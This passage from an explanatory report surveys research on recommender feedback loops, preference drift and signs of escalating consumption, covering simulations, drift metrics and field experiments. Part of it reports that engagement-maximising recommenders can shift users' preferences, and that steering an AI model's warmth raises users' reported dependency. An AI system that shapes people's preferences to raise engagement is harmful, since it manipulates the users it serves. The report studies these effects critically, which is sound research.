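| Never picks true crime | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| Half as likely to pick a true-crime video as any other | 50% | 42% | 34% | 27% | 21% |
| Equally likely | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 50% | 55% | 60% | 64% | 69% |

If he has become indifferent to true crime, his profile on average never recovers from the trial. If he has a mild liking for it that doesn't change, the profile still climbs towards 100%.

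### How platforms soften the response

Many large recommenders learn from data how much weight to give recent actions, instead of using a fixed half-life. Recent actions deserve a lot of weight because a user's latest choice is a good clue to the next one. *Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (2026) examined 4,997 users of the shopping site Taobao and found that items a user chose consecutively had an average similarity score of 0.63, compared with about 0.24 when the order was shuffled.

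A system can rely too heavily on recent activity. At Pinterest, where people save and share images called Pins, engineers gave a ranking model access to users' latest actions. *Rethinking Personalized Ranking at Pinterest* (2022) reports that engaging with one food Pin could fill the next page with food. The engineers reduced this effect by hiding some stretches of recent activity from the model during training, so that it had to learn from older behaviour too.

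*TransAct* (2023) reports that adding recent actions to a later Pinterest model made the Pins on people's pages 2–3% less diverse, and that hiding random stretches of time during training reduced the drop in diversity to 1%. The next version, *TransAct V2* (2025), used much longer histories and increased diversity by 0.45% and time on the app by 1.41% compared with its predecessor. Longer histories evidently don't have to reduce engagement, although the new version also changed other things.

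Another approach is to keep two profiles. *Bridging Behavior and Semantics for Time-aware Cross-Domain Sequential Recommendation* (2026) models long-term and short-term preferences separately, each changing at its own speed. A simple version for the man in the example could use a slow profile with a half-life of 90 days and a fast one with a half-life of 7 days. After the trial week, true crime would make up 5% of the slow profile and 50% of the fast one. The system could infer from this gap that the interest is new, but not whether it is temporary, because the gap would be the same a week into an escalation.

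No single half-life will suit every service. *Beyond Static Calibration* (2024) compared recommendations with users' histories over windows of different lengths and found that the effect of changing preferences depended on the kind of data.

### What drift scores measure

Systems that try to measure preference drift often compare one period with the next. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the categories a person chose in each. If P_i and Q_i are the shares of category i in the two periods, and M_i is their average,

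JSD = ½ Σ P_i log₂(P_i/M_i) + ½ Σ Q_i log₂(Q_i/M_i)

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two periods have no category in common. For someone who goes from 80% frauds and 20% murders to the reverse, it is 0.28.

Two simpler measures are

novelty rate = items never chosen in an earlier period / all items chosen in this period

rating change = mean rating in this period − mean rating in the previous one

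*MEMOIR* combines all three ideas in one score for each Amazon shopper, using calendar months as periods. For ratings, it uses the variance of the monthly means instead of the signed change, so rising and falling satisfaction count the same. It then rescales each measure to 0–1 and averages them.

This score can be identical for a viewer who settles and one who escalates, for example, if each watches only one kind of video a month and never repeats a video.

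| Month | Viewer who settles | Viewer who escalates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | frauds, mean rating 4 | frauds, mean rating 4 |
| 2 | graphic murders, mean rating 5 | kidnappings, mean rating 5 |
| 3 | frauds, mean rating 4 | graphic murders, mean rating 4 |

For both viewers, the divergence is 1 at each change of month, every video is new, and the variance of the ratings is 0.22, so the score cannot show that one of them went back. The divergence treats categories as unordered labels, so a move from frauds to art thefts counts as much as a move from frauds to graphic murders. If the catalogue files everything under "true crime", the divergence is 0 for both viewers throughout.

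Small samples could explain much of the preference drift that *MEMOIR* reports. *MEMOIR* finds an average divergence of 0.795 between adjacent months and concludes that drift is pervasive. But someone who reviews one product a month, and whose taste is constant and spread evenly over five categories, would average 0.8, because their category would differ from the previous month's four times out of five.

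Seasonal variation can also look like a change in preferences, as it did among South Korea's new bettors. *SIFT* (2026), which studies the search filters that Airbnb guests use, avoids this by comparing two separate twelve-month periods for each guest. However, comparing yearly totals shows that a guest's habits changed but not when, and a three-week trial would barely affect the totals.

### Adding a direction

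Unlike its drift score, *MEMOIR*'s recommender uses direction. It represents each month as a point in a space where similar products lie close together, and draws an arrow from each month to the next. The cosine of the angle between two successive arrows is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Moving from frauds to graphic murders and back would give a value near −1, whereas steady escalation would give a positive one.

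This could help identify people who go back, but the system instead adds a penalty during training whenever the cosine falls below a set margin. It therefore learns to predict that a change will continue, which is wrong for someone whose trial is about to end. *MEMOIR* acknowledges that the penalty may hurt users with seasonal or alternating tastes. Removing the penalty made almost no difference to the ranking of the next product (0.0644 without, 0.0643 with, on a scale where 1 is perfect), but that test didn't measure whether direction helps distinguish a passing interest from a lasting one.

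Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Exploration Preference for E-Commerce Recommendation*, developed a measure of whether a shopper's interests are widening or narrowing. They took the last few items a person had looked at on Etsy and calculated their spread, which is the average squared distance from their centre. With each new item they computed

(new spread − old spread) / average of the two

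This value lies between −2 and 2, and is positive when interests widen. If the spread rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the value is 0.4. Among 799 Etsy users, the value was negative on average just before a purchase, as people compared similar products, and noticeably higher just afterwards.

This measure has a sign, so it can show breadth increasing or decreasing, which the *MEMOIR* score can't. It still doesn't capture where the range is centred, so someone who settles into calm retellings of frauds and someone who ends up watching only crime-scene footage both register as narrowing.

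### Looking for interests that will pass

*Learning from Atypical Behavior* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2022) focuses on temporary interests, such as that of a football fan who watches basketball during the NBA finals and then goes back to football. Other systems often discard such behaviour as noise, so they can't serve the interest while it lasts. In each of three datasets, over 70% of users had at least one choice from a category that was very rare for them.

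Du and colleagues train two programs together. One recommends an item, and the other estimates the probability that choosing it would be atypical for the user. The second program sorts items into a normal set, which represents the user's general preference, and an atypical set, which represents temporary interest. Both programs receive a higher reward when the user seems likely to choose the recommended items.

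Nobody labelled any interest as temporary, so the method assumes that unusual interests will pass. But the first step of an escalation is also unusual. The reward is also an estimate, because the user never saw the new recommendations. The estimate comes from a standard model that gives each person one fixed set of tastes for the whole dataset, so it can't represent an interest that has ended.

*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* gives a formal definition of the point at which further exploration stops helping. If E is how varied or novel the recommendations are and U is their usefulness to the user, a person is saturated at the level of E where

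the expected change in U from a small increase in E ≤ 0

To find this point, the study sorted recommendations into groups from least to most varied and compared the average usefulness of neighbouring groups. It used film ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users and listening records from 1,000 Last.fm users. It measured usefulness mainly as the chance that a list contained the user's next choice. On Last.fm, one standard model became steadily less accurate as its lists became more varied, while another improved at first and then levelled off. Users with short histories seemed to reach saturation earlier.

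That last finding needs caution because the study counted each person as saturated at the first step where usefulness failed to rise. If variety made no difference and the averages for five groups varied only by chance, half of the users would appear saturated at the first step, and only 1 in 120 would show a rise at every step. If variety does help a little, chance will hide the benefit more often in short histories, where each average is based on fewer observations.

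Saturation concerns how much variety a person can use, so it is also different from settling. The woman in the true-crime example was watching fewer kinds of crime as the intensity rose, so she could have been saturated with variety while escalating.

Researchers can use logged data to test whether a method predicts people's next choices better than other methods. With a long enough record, they can also see which bursts ended and test how many of those a method would have classified as temporary in the first week. But logged data can't show whether a burst would have ended sooner if the person had been shown a different page, or whether the person was glad it ended. MovieLens users never rated the study's more varied lists, so we don't know whether they would have disliked them.

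### Assistants that remember

AI assistants with long-term memory face a similar problem, although people sometimes tell them that a preference has changed. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) points out that earlier tests of assistants' memory put little weight on information that users later corrected or withdrew. One task in its test is to suggest a different sort of film to someone who has become bored with Christopher Nolan's films.

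An assistant that searches old conversations for passages similar to the current request can easily retrieve an outdated preference. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows a simulated user who gives up spicy food and pork and starts to like Cantonese food and durian. An assistant that kept a running summary crossed out the old preferences and did better over her 20 tasks than one that searched past text. *TransMem* (2026) goes further by storing each change as a separate record, so the assistant can retrieve the update as well as the old and new preferences.

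*HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether an assistant can infer a change in preferences before the user mentions it. In its simulated conversations, life events change users' preferences, and data from real people followed over time determine how often and how much. Because the changes are simulated, the researchers know the cause of each one, which they could not learn from an ordinary log. The test only covers changes caused by events in the user's life, though the same approach could include preferences that grow because the assistant keeps satisfying them.

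*PersonaMem-v3* comes closest to the distinction between exploration and escalation. It treats a spike in behaviour as ambiguous because the spike may reflect a short-term need, curiosity about an event or the start of a lasting interest. An assistant has to decide whether to promote the preference, keep it as tentative, give it less weight or ignore it.

The scoring guide for *ClawRec* (2026), a recommender built on an AI agent, similarly distinguishes active needs from one-off tasks and from interests that are cooling, expired or suppressed. Neither list has a category for self-reinforcing interests. Under the *ClawRec* guide, an escalating interest would count as active, and a system would get full marks for representing it at full strength.

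### Models of how recommendations change people

The methods above try to track a user's preferences. Other research models how recommendations might change them. Curmei and colleagues translate three psychological effects into equations, where π is the user's preference, v is the recommended item, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the preference changes.

Mere exposure: π(t+1) = π(t) + γ·(v(t) − π(t))

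Conditioning: π(t+1) = π(t) + γ·|s(t)|·(sign(s(t))·v(t) − π(t))

Adaptation: π(t+1) = π(t) + γ·(b − π(t))

In the first, the preference moves part of the way towards whatever the system shows. In the second, the preference moves towards the item if the surprise s is positive, meaning the item is better than the user has come to expect, and away from it if the item disappoints. In the third, the preference drifts back to a fixed baseline b, whatever the system recommends.

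In the full models, π and v are lists of numbers, but a single intensity scale can show how mere exposure works. If a viewer starts at 1, the system keeps showing videos at 5, and γ is 0.2, her preference follows 5 − 4(0.8)^t. The same curve described a viewer discovering a fixed taste and a viewer whose reference point recovers. If the system instead always shows something one point above her current preference, and γ is 0.6, her preference climbs by 0.6 a week until the catalogue has nothing more intense to show. The equation for her preference has the same form in both cases, so whether her preference levels off or keeps rising depends on the recommender.

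Adding adaptation pulls her preference back towards its baseline. With videos at 5, a baseline of 1, and speeds of 0.2 for exposure and 0.1 for adaptation, her preference levels off at about 3.7. If the videos stop, it returns towards 1, with the gap shrinking by a tenth each week.

Curmei and colleagues simulated users choosing among 1,000 items. Under mere exposure, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating drew users all the way to that item, while random recommendations kept them near neutral. Under conditioning, preferences cycled. A user liked an item more and more until it stopped being a pleasant surprise. One slight disappointment then started a decline, the system kept recommending the item, and the user ended up bored with it until something else surprised them. Curmei and colleagues say they know of no evidence for such cycles in psychology, so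 they may be a flaw in the equation.

They prove that no mixture of the three effects can make a preference grow without limit. This follows from their choice of equations, which they haven't fitted to real users. None of the equations includes tolerance. The conditioning model comes closest, because good experiences raise expectations, but its users lose interest instead of looking for something stronger.

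In one simulation, a recommender that deliberately kept pushing users in whatever direction they had last moved got higher ratings and more varied consumption than the standard one. Both measures improved because the recommender was changing what users wanted, so varied consumption can be a misleading sign of health.

### When does the loop have a stable point?

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, prove a more worrying result. In their model, the system gives each item a score z for a user and predicts that the user will like it with probability

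σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The user's actual chance of liking it is a little higher if the score is positive, and a little lower if it is negative:

actual chance = σ(z) + γ·α·r(z), where r(z) = 2.33·z·e^(−z²)

The factor α keeps the result between 0 and 1. It equals 1 − σ(z) for positive scores and σ(z) for negative ones. The numbers below are for γ = 0.5.

| Score | Predicted chance of liking | Actual chance |
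|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 79% |
| 1 | 73% | 85% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.6% |

Whenever the system raises an item's score to match the user's behaviour, the user likes the item slightly more than the new score predicts, so the score never catches up. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, as long as the items vary in every feature the system uses, the only point of balance is where every score is zero. This balance is unstable because even a slight preference will grow. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) describes this as amplification in the absence of outside intervention.

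The proof assumes that the user always stays ahead of the system's estimate. The user's liking also depends entirely on that estimate, so if the platform deleted its records and reset every score to zero, the user would at once become indifferent to everything. Curmei and colleagues criticise this kind of model for letting the estimate act directly on the true preference. They also consider unlimited interest in one type of content implausible, although in this model an ever-growing score means only that the chance of liking an item approaches 100%.

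A pull back towards the person's original tastes changes the result. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, such a pull gives the loop a single stable point, which users approach quickly. In one dimension, with original taste u₀, recommended item v, and pulls of strength β and a towards them, that point is

(β·u₀ + a·v)/(β + a)

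If a user's original taste is 1 and the system keeps recommending a 5, the user settles at 3 when the two pull equally hard, and at 4.2 when the recommendation pulls four times as hard. So recovery makes the rise level off, as it did for the chasing viewer, but possibly far from where the user began.

A user's initial preferences can also matter. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) models users who move towards items they already lean towards and away from those they don't. If the system keeps repeating one item forever, they end up fully in favour of it or fully against it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) models a recommender that assumes tastes are fixed, while its users drift towards what it shows them. The more it sticks to what has worked instead of trying other items, the more it can polarise its users.

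These models give different results on whether people settle because they are built on different assumptions about people, and more simulation can't show which assumption is right. Kalimeris and colleagues ran an experiment on Facebook, with about 37,000 users in each of two groups. In the treatment group, if borderline nudity made up more than 25% of the videos a user had been shown over a week, the system cut the scores of such videos to a tenth. Over three weeks, the treatment group saw less borderline nudity, and their likes, comments and other interactions increased by up to 2%.

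The increase suggests that the system had been giving many of them more than they wanted. This fits the case of the man whose profile was still full of true crime after he had lost interest. The experiment doesn't show that earlier exposure had made anyone want more, because people see less of something when the platform shows less of it, whatever they want.

### Comparing with a random recommender

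In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to judge changes in preferences without deciding in advance which ones are bad. They ask how a person's preferences would have developed under random recommendations, and call these changes natural. A recommender deserves a closer look if its users end up with preferences very different from those.

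To measure the difference, they take the items a person chose under the real recommender and value them twice, once by the preferences the person then had and once by the natural ones. If x(t) is the chosen item, u(t) the actual preference and n(t) the natural one, the distance is the expected total of

x(t)·u(t) − x(t)·n(t)

A large distance means the person enjoys things they would otherwise have cared little for. Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users with three recommenders. The first maximised immediate engagement and the second long-term engagement. The third also aimed for long-term engagement, but was rewarded for items that suited the users' initial and natural preferences.

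| Value of the chosen items by | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with added credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The distance from natural preferences is 3.70 for the first recommender, 8.58 for the second and 0.71 for the third. The second got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences to those that were easiest to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that this would increase engagement, and they say that real settings may differ.

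This baseline would flag escalation from some causes but not others. It would flag it for the viewer whose preference moves towards whatever she sees. A system that shows only videos at 5 brings her preference to 5, while random videos spread evenly from 1 to 5 keep it around 3 on average. The baseline flags this difference even though her preference has stopped rising.

If a random page is long enough, the chasing viewer whose reference point never recovers will usually find a strong enough video there too, so she climbs by 0.6 a week with either recommender. The distance is therefore zero, and her escalation counts as natural under this baseline.

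It can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the discovering viewer closes a fifth of the remaining distance to her fixed taste each week with a good recommender, but only a tenth with random pages. After four weeks, she is choosing videos at about 3.4 with the recommender and 2.4 with random pages. If the system infers her preferences from her choices, it will report a shift, although the recommender has only helped her find what she would have liked from the start.

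Carroll and colleagues also compare users with their own initial preferences. This comparison would flag the chasing viewer, but it would flag the discovering viewer and Marshall's music lover too.

A platform would also need to know what people would have done if shown random pages, and few platforms would show everyone random pages for months. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a model on ordinary logs to predict this behaviour. In their simulations, the model ranked the recommenders correctly, though some of its estimates were far from the true values. The method requires an assumed rule for how preferences produce choices, and logs from varied recommenders. Even then, the model must make the same prediction for two viewers with identical records, even if one is discovering a taste she already had and the other is developing a new one.

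## Which signals point to escalation, and how reliable are they?

The same record of choices can come from a viewer discovering an existing taste or acquiring a new one, so a preference learner needs other evidence. Five signals seem plausible: intensity that keeps rising, a narrowing range of choices, a quick return after a break, continued use after enjoyment fades, and failure to keep self-set limits. Hardly anyone has tested these signals against confirmed cases of escalation. Most of the evidence concerns related outcomes, such as distress, loss of control or self-exclusion from a betting site.

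### Rising intensity and narrowing breadth

A continuing rise in intensity or amount is part of the definition of escalation, so a long plateau in both is evidence against it, unless the viewer has reached the top of the scale. But a rise can have many other causes, including a feed that offers stronger videos every week. In gambling records, which provide the best test of this signal, rising stakes gave some warning of later self-exclusion but didn't show that earlier bets had caused the rise.

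Narrowing breadth is probably the weakest of the five signals. It could mean that one kind of material has made the others seem dull, but people also narrow their choices when they have found what they like, and a recommender can narrow a feed within hours. Escalation may even increase breadth. Ince and colleagues describe men who skip between many tabs or clips in one sitting, possibly using novelty to overcome a dulled response. A system that relied on narrowing to detect escalation would miss these men. Nobody seems to have tested whether narrowing predicts a later rise in intensity.

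### How soon people come back

Someone who reopens an app an hour after closing it may have a strong urge for more, or may have received a notification. A quick return may also show only that the user has rested, because a break can revive interest that had worn off. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users whose interest runs down with extended use. Without this feature, the model would predict that people who get consistently good recommendations will keep visiting more and more often forever. The choices people make when they return are more informative, since a viewer whose reference point has recovered comes back to milder videos.

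The timing of visits might still help to separate impulse from considered choice. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, build on the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, but they look at when people return instead of how long they stay. They assume that every visit makes another more likely, through an impulsive pull that fades fast and a deliberate one that fades slowly:

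visit rate = base rate + sum over past visits of (a·f·e^(−f·s) + b·g·e^(−g·s))

Here s is the time since a past visit, and f and g are the speeds at which the impulsive and deliberate pulls fade. The sizes of the pulls, a and b, depend on how moreish and how valuable that visit's content was.

The main simulations set f to 4 and g to 1. If time is in days and a and b are equal, the impulsive pull is four times as strong as the deliberate one just after a visit, but only a fifth as strong a day later. Content that brings people back within the hour but not the next day would therefore count as moreish, and content that brings them back days later would count as valuable.

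Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, their method will recover both pulls given enough data. However, they tested it only on artificial sessions generated by the same model, and it needs a lot of them. One experiment used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions. A person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many. They suggest pooling the records of similar users, but this again risks mistaking differences between people for changes within them.

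The method also fails when the two pulls fade at the same speed. It deliberately excludes long-term addictive use, which is a serious gap for detecting escalation. If a person's appetite for graphic videos lasted for months, as the escalated rats' appetite for cocaine did, the model would classify it as a slowly fading pull and rate the videos as good for her.

### When wanting outlasts liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. If someone keeps seeking something they like less and less, this could be a sign of escalation, but it could also be habit, or loyalty to something that is still useful.

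Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this with conversations. They altered the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less inclined to build a relationship with the user, for example by expressing emotion or taking a personal interest. The five settings ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one setting each, and participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal matters and half discussed government policy. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

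In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0–100 scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session. People hardly became bored with warmth, and more than half of the change came from their growing to like the cold versions. Still, a developer who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth.

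Meanwhile, several measures of wanting rose. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. This separation distress was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. But most of this rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI, so it may partly reflect sadness about the study ending rather than a growing desire for the conversations.

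The answers about the future are harder to explain this way. At the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship than those who had used the cold ones, after adjustment for their answers at the start. People were randomly assigned to the versions, so the warmth must have caused the difference, apart from sampling error. This is state dependence in what people say they will seek. Among those who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 1.3 points and could easily have been chance. This suggests that repetition matters, although people weren't randomly assigned between the two studies.

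Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| rose | rose | 45.2% |
| fell | fell | 18.1% |
| rose | fell | 13.8% |
| fell | rose | 23.0% |

They describe the last group as showing signals of dependency. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more fell into this group, a difference of roughly four percentage points. Most people in the group would therefore probably have been there with a cold version too. The classification also uses only the direction of each trend, so a tiny fall in liking counts as much as a large one. Sadness in the final week could have put many people in the "rose" category for wanting.

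The trial could not observe escalating use. The researchers fixed the number of sessions, paid people £12 an hour to attend, and kept each person on one warmth setting, so nobody could talk to the AI more often or move to a warmer version. The results give some reason to doubt that people would have moved to a warmer version, because engagingness, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the second-warmest of the five settings. But someone who had spent a month with a moderately warm version might have reacted differently to the warmest than someone who started with it.

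### Inferring a climb from one moment

A survey that questions people only once can't follow liking and wanting over time. Some surveys instead look for a mismatch between the two at a single moment. *Crossing the Line* scores escalation for each category of pornography as

frequency of viewing × (4 − arousal)

Both ratings run from 0 to 4, so the score runs from 0 to 16. A man who often watches something (3) that he finds only slightly arousing (1) scores 9.

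The researchers concede that curiosity or openness to new experience could produce the same score, and that a definitive test would have to follow people over time. The score can also miss escalation. A man who has moved to stronger and stronger material and finds his latest category very arousing scores 0 for it, no matter how often he watches it.

A gap between what people choose and what they like can also exist from the first day. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them (cited in Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*). *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) similarly argues that behavioural records give too much weight to fast, reactive choices.

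Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, try to use this gap to recover what people value. In their model, every item has an enrichment E, its lasting value to the user, and a temptation T, its immediate pull. Choices and ratings both mix the two, but ratings give more weight to enrichment:

choice score = c·E + (1 − c)·T

rating score = r·E + (1 − r)·T, with r greater than c

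Suppose c is 0.3 and r is 0.8. A calm documentary has an enrichment (E) of 8 and a temptation (T) of 2, and a graphic video has an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 9. The graphic video has the higher choice score, 7.2 to 3.8, but the documentary has the higher rating score, 6.8 to 4.2. A system that knew the weights could calculate E and T from the two scores. Anwar and colleagues found that recommendations based on this approach beat those that ignored temptation, both in simulations and with film ratings from MovieLens.

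Enrichment and temptation stay fixed in the model, so it describes a constant conflict, like the one between the two selves that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. To detect escalation, a platform would need repeated ratings from the same person to see whether the gap between their choices and ratings was widening as the intensity rose.

### How often people answer

Most people rate very few of the things they watch. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire on a short-video platform run by the Chinese company Kuaishou. It appears below about 0.5% of the videos people watch and asks whether they are satisfied. Fewer than 2% of these questionnaires get a click, so the platform receives less than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, someone who watched 200 videos a day would answer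 about once every 50 days, which is too rarely for the platform to tell from her answers whether her enjoyment had faded over five weeks.

Longer surveys may not solve the problem. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low participation in weekly surveys on a news research platform, even though the researchers kept them short.

Platforms fill in the missing answers with predictions. Cunningham and colleagues summarise a workshop with participants from seven large platforms, one of which reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. The predictions therefore accounted for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in people's answers. That is far too weak to track one person's enjoyment, though the predictions may still improve rankings across millions of users. Because the prediction models learn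 partly from engagement, they may predict high satisfaction for someone who keeps watching videos she no longer likes.

Li and colleagues used the real answers to train Kuaishou's ranking model and tested it for seven days in two parts of the service. Dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% in one and 1.1% in the other, while watch time rose by about half a percent in both. So viewing and satisfaction can rise together, at least for a week. The test was too short to detect the sort of change that Kirk and colleagues found over a month.

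Questions about satisfaction with a whole platform are even less sensitive. Workshop participants agreed that most changes to ranking affect the answers too little to measure reliably.

### Limits that people set and break

Someone who decides to watch less and fails is acting against her own stated wish, which no ordinary click or view can show. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,761 Spanish pupils with an average age of 14.8 in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, and compared signs that many questionnaires combine into a single addiction score.

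One group of signs included failed attempts to cut down, withdrawal, conflict and using social media to escape bad feelings. Pupils who scored higher on this group were more depressed, anxious and lonely. The second group included thinking about social media a lot and feeling an urge to use it more and more. Among pupils with similar scores on the first group, those who scored higher on the second tended to be less distressed.

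This seems to contradict Ince and colleagues, who found that men who needed more and more pornography had more trouble controlling their use. But the two studies measured different outcomes, and Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues adjusted for poor control. Wanting more and more is closer to escalation, while failing to limit use is closer to harm, so a person may show one sign without the other. Both surveys questioned people only once, so neither could show which sign came first.

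Failed limits are also very common. In *Social media and functional deterioration*, a survey of university students, 61.5% had uninstalled a social network at some point, and about 71% of those had relapsed, or 43% of all the students. If 2% of all the students were escalating and every one of them had relapsed, they would still make up less than 5% of the students who relapsed. Some of the others may have reinstalled an app because their friends used it to make plans.

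A platform will also miss most people's attempts to cut back. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of people use any controls over what they see, other than following accounts. In internal research at Meta, 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. So a platform can't conclude that a viewer is happy with how much she watches just because she hasn't set a limit.

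### When most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag users who aren't escalating if escalation is rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 users are escalating, and a detector catches 80% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | Escalating | Not escalating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alarm | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |

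Only 160 of the 1,140 alarms are right, or about 14%. An alarm this unreliable might justify asking a user whether she likes where her recommendations are heading, but it would be a poor reason to hide videos from her. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to avoid flagging 98.4% of the people who aren't escalating.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 2%, and nobody knows what share of a video service's users are escalating. *Six addiction components of problematic social media use* cites a meta-analysis that estimated that 17.42% of users have problematic social media use. At that rate, 63% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. But problematic use is not the same as escalation, and Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argue that questionnaires inflate such figures by counting enthusiasm as a symptom.

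Combining signals would help if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a second detector is as accurate as the first, and the system acts only when both raise an alarm. With unrelated errors, it would flag 128 escalating users and 98 others, so 57% of its alarms would be right. But the errors are probably related, because an event such as a notorious murder trial could make many people's viewing both more graphic and less varied for a few weeks. If half of the people wrongly flagged by the first detector also set off the second, there would be 490 false alarms, and only 21% of alarms would be right.

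Checking people repeatedly makes false alarms more common. If the original detector ran every week and each week's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 34% of the users who weren't escalating within four weeks, and nearly all of them within a year. In practice, it would probably repeat its mistakes on the same people, so it would wrongly flag fewer users, but some of them many times.

### What waiting costs

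A system can reduce its errors by collecting more data before it acts. Suppose 2% of viewers with rising intensity follow the path of the chasing viewer whose reference point never recovers, and the rest follow the discovering viewer's path. The system has the exact curve for each path, but its weekly intensity ratings are typically off by one point. It sets its threshold to always catch 80% of the chasing viewers.

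| Weeks of data | Discovering viewers wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right | Intensity the chasing viewer has reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 2% | 3.4 |
| 7 | 52% | 3% | 4.6 |
| 9 | 13% | 11% | 5.8 |
| 10 | 3% | 37% | 6.4 |
| 11 | 0.2% | 88% | 7.0 |

After five weeks, the detector is hardly better than picking people at random. By the time most of its alarms are right, the chasing viewer has gone from 3.4 to 7.0, and the system has probably recommended many of the videos that took her there. Real detectors would need longer, because nobody knows the curves in advance and people don't follow them so closely. No amount of waiting would identify the viewer whose path matches the discovery curve exactly.

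The delay can be much longer for signals of lasting value. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users. The filters against clickbait and advert-heavy pages had the biggest effects. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, which would have suggested that people were better off without the filters, but after two years they were less active.

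Some platforms try to avoid the wait by forecasting. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a model for the audio service Spotify that predicts how strong a listening habit a user will form with an item, based partly on their history with it. In repeated experiments, recommendations using these forecasts led to lasting relationships between listeners and creators and more use of the app. Such a forecast might help identify trials that will soon end. It would be less useful for identifying escalation, because a listener who has found a favourite podcast and one whose appetite grows with listening will both keep coming back.

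## Which study designs would settle the question?

To find out whether past viewing makes a person want more, researchers can change her viewing and then let her choose freely. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, did this for time spent on social media, and their experiment is the best starting point for a test of escalation.

### An experiment with phone use

In spring 2020, a study recruited about 2,000 American adults through adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants used these for a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

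For three weeks, a randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of these apps, up to $150. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than people who had no bonus, a reduction of 39%. After the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that.

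The study randomly chose who could earn the bonus, so lasting differences between people can't explain the gap. Using the apps less in one month made people use them less in the next. This is state dependence, which Allcott and colleagues call habit formation.

The effect persisted but was fading, so it doesn't show escalation. In the second period after the bonus it was about 63% as large as in the first, and at that rate it would halve every four and a half weeks. If increases work the same way as decreases, the effect of an extra hour of use would also fade. For use to keep climbing, each rise would have to lead to a later rise at least as large. Average use stayed fairly steady throughout among people who had neither the bonus nor the limits described below.

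Habit formation may also be good for people. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) write that habit alone "could reflect learning or investment that benefits users". Someone who has learned which cooking channels suit her gets more out of YouTube than a newcomer, and she would have learned less if she had spent three weeks away.

The experiment also tested for unwanted app use. A separate random draw gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. The tool was optional, but in the final weeks 78% of them still had limits tight enough to restrict their usual use. Access to the tool cut use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks.

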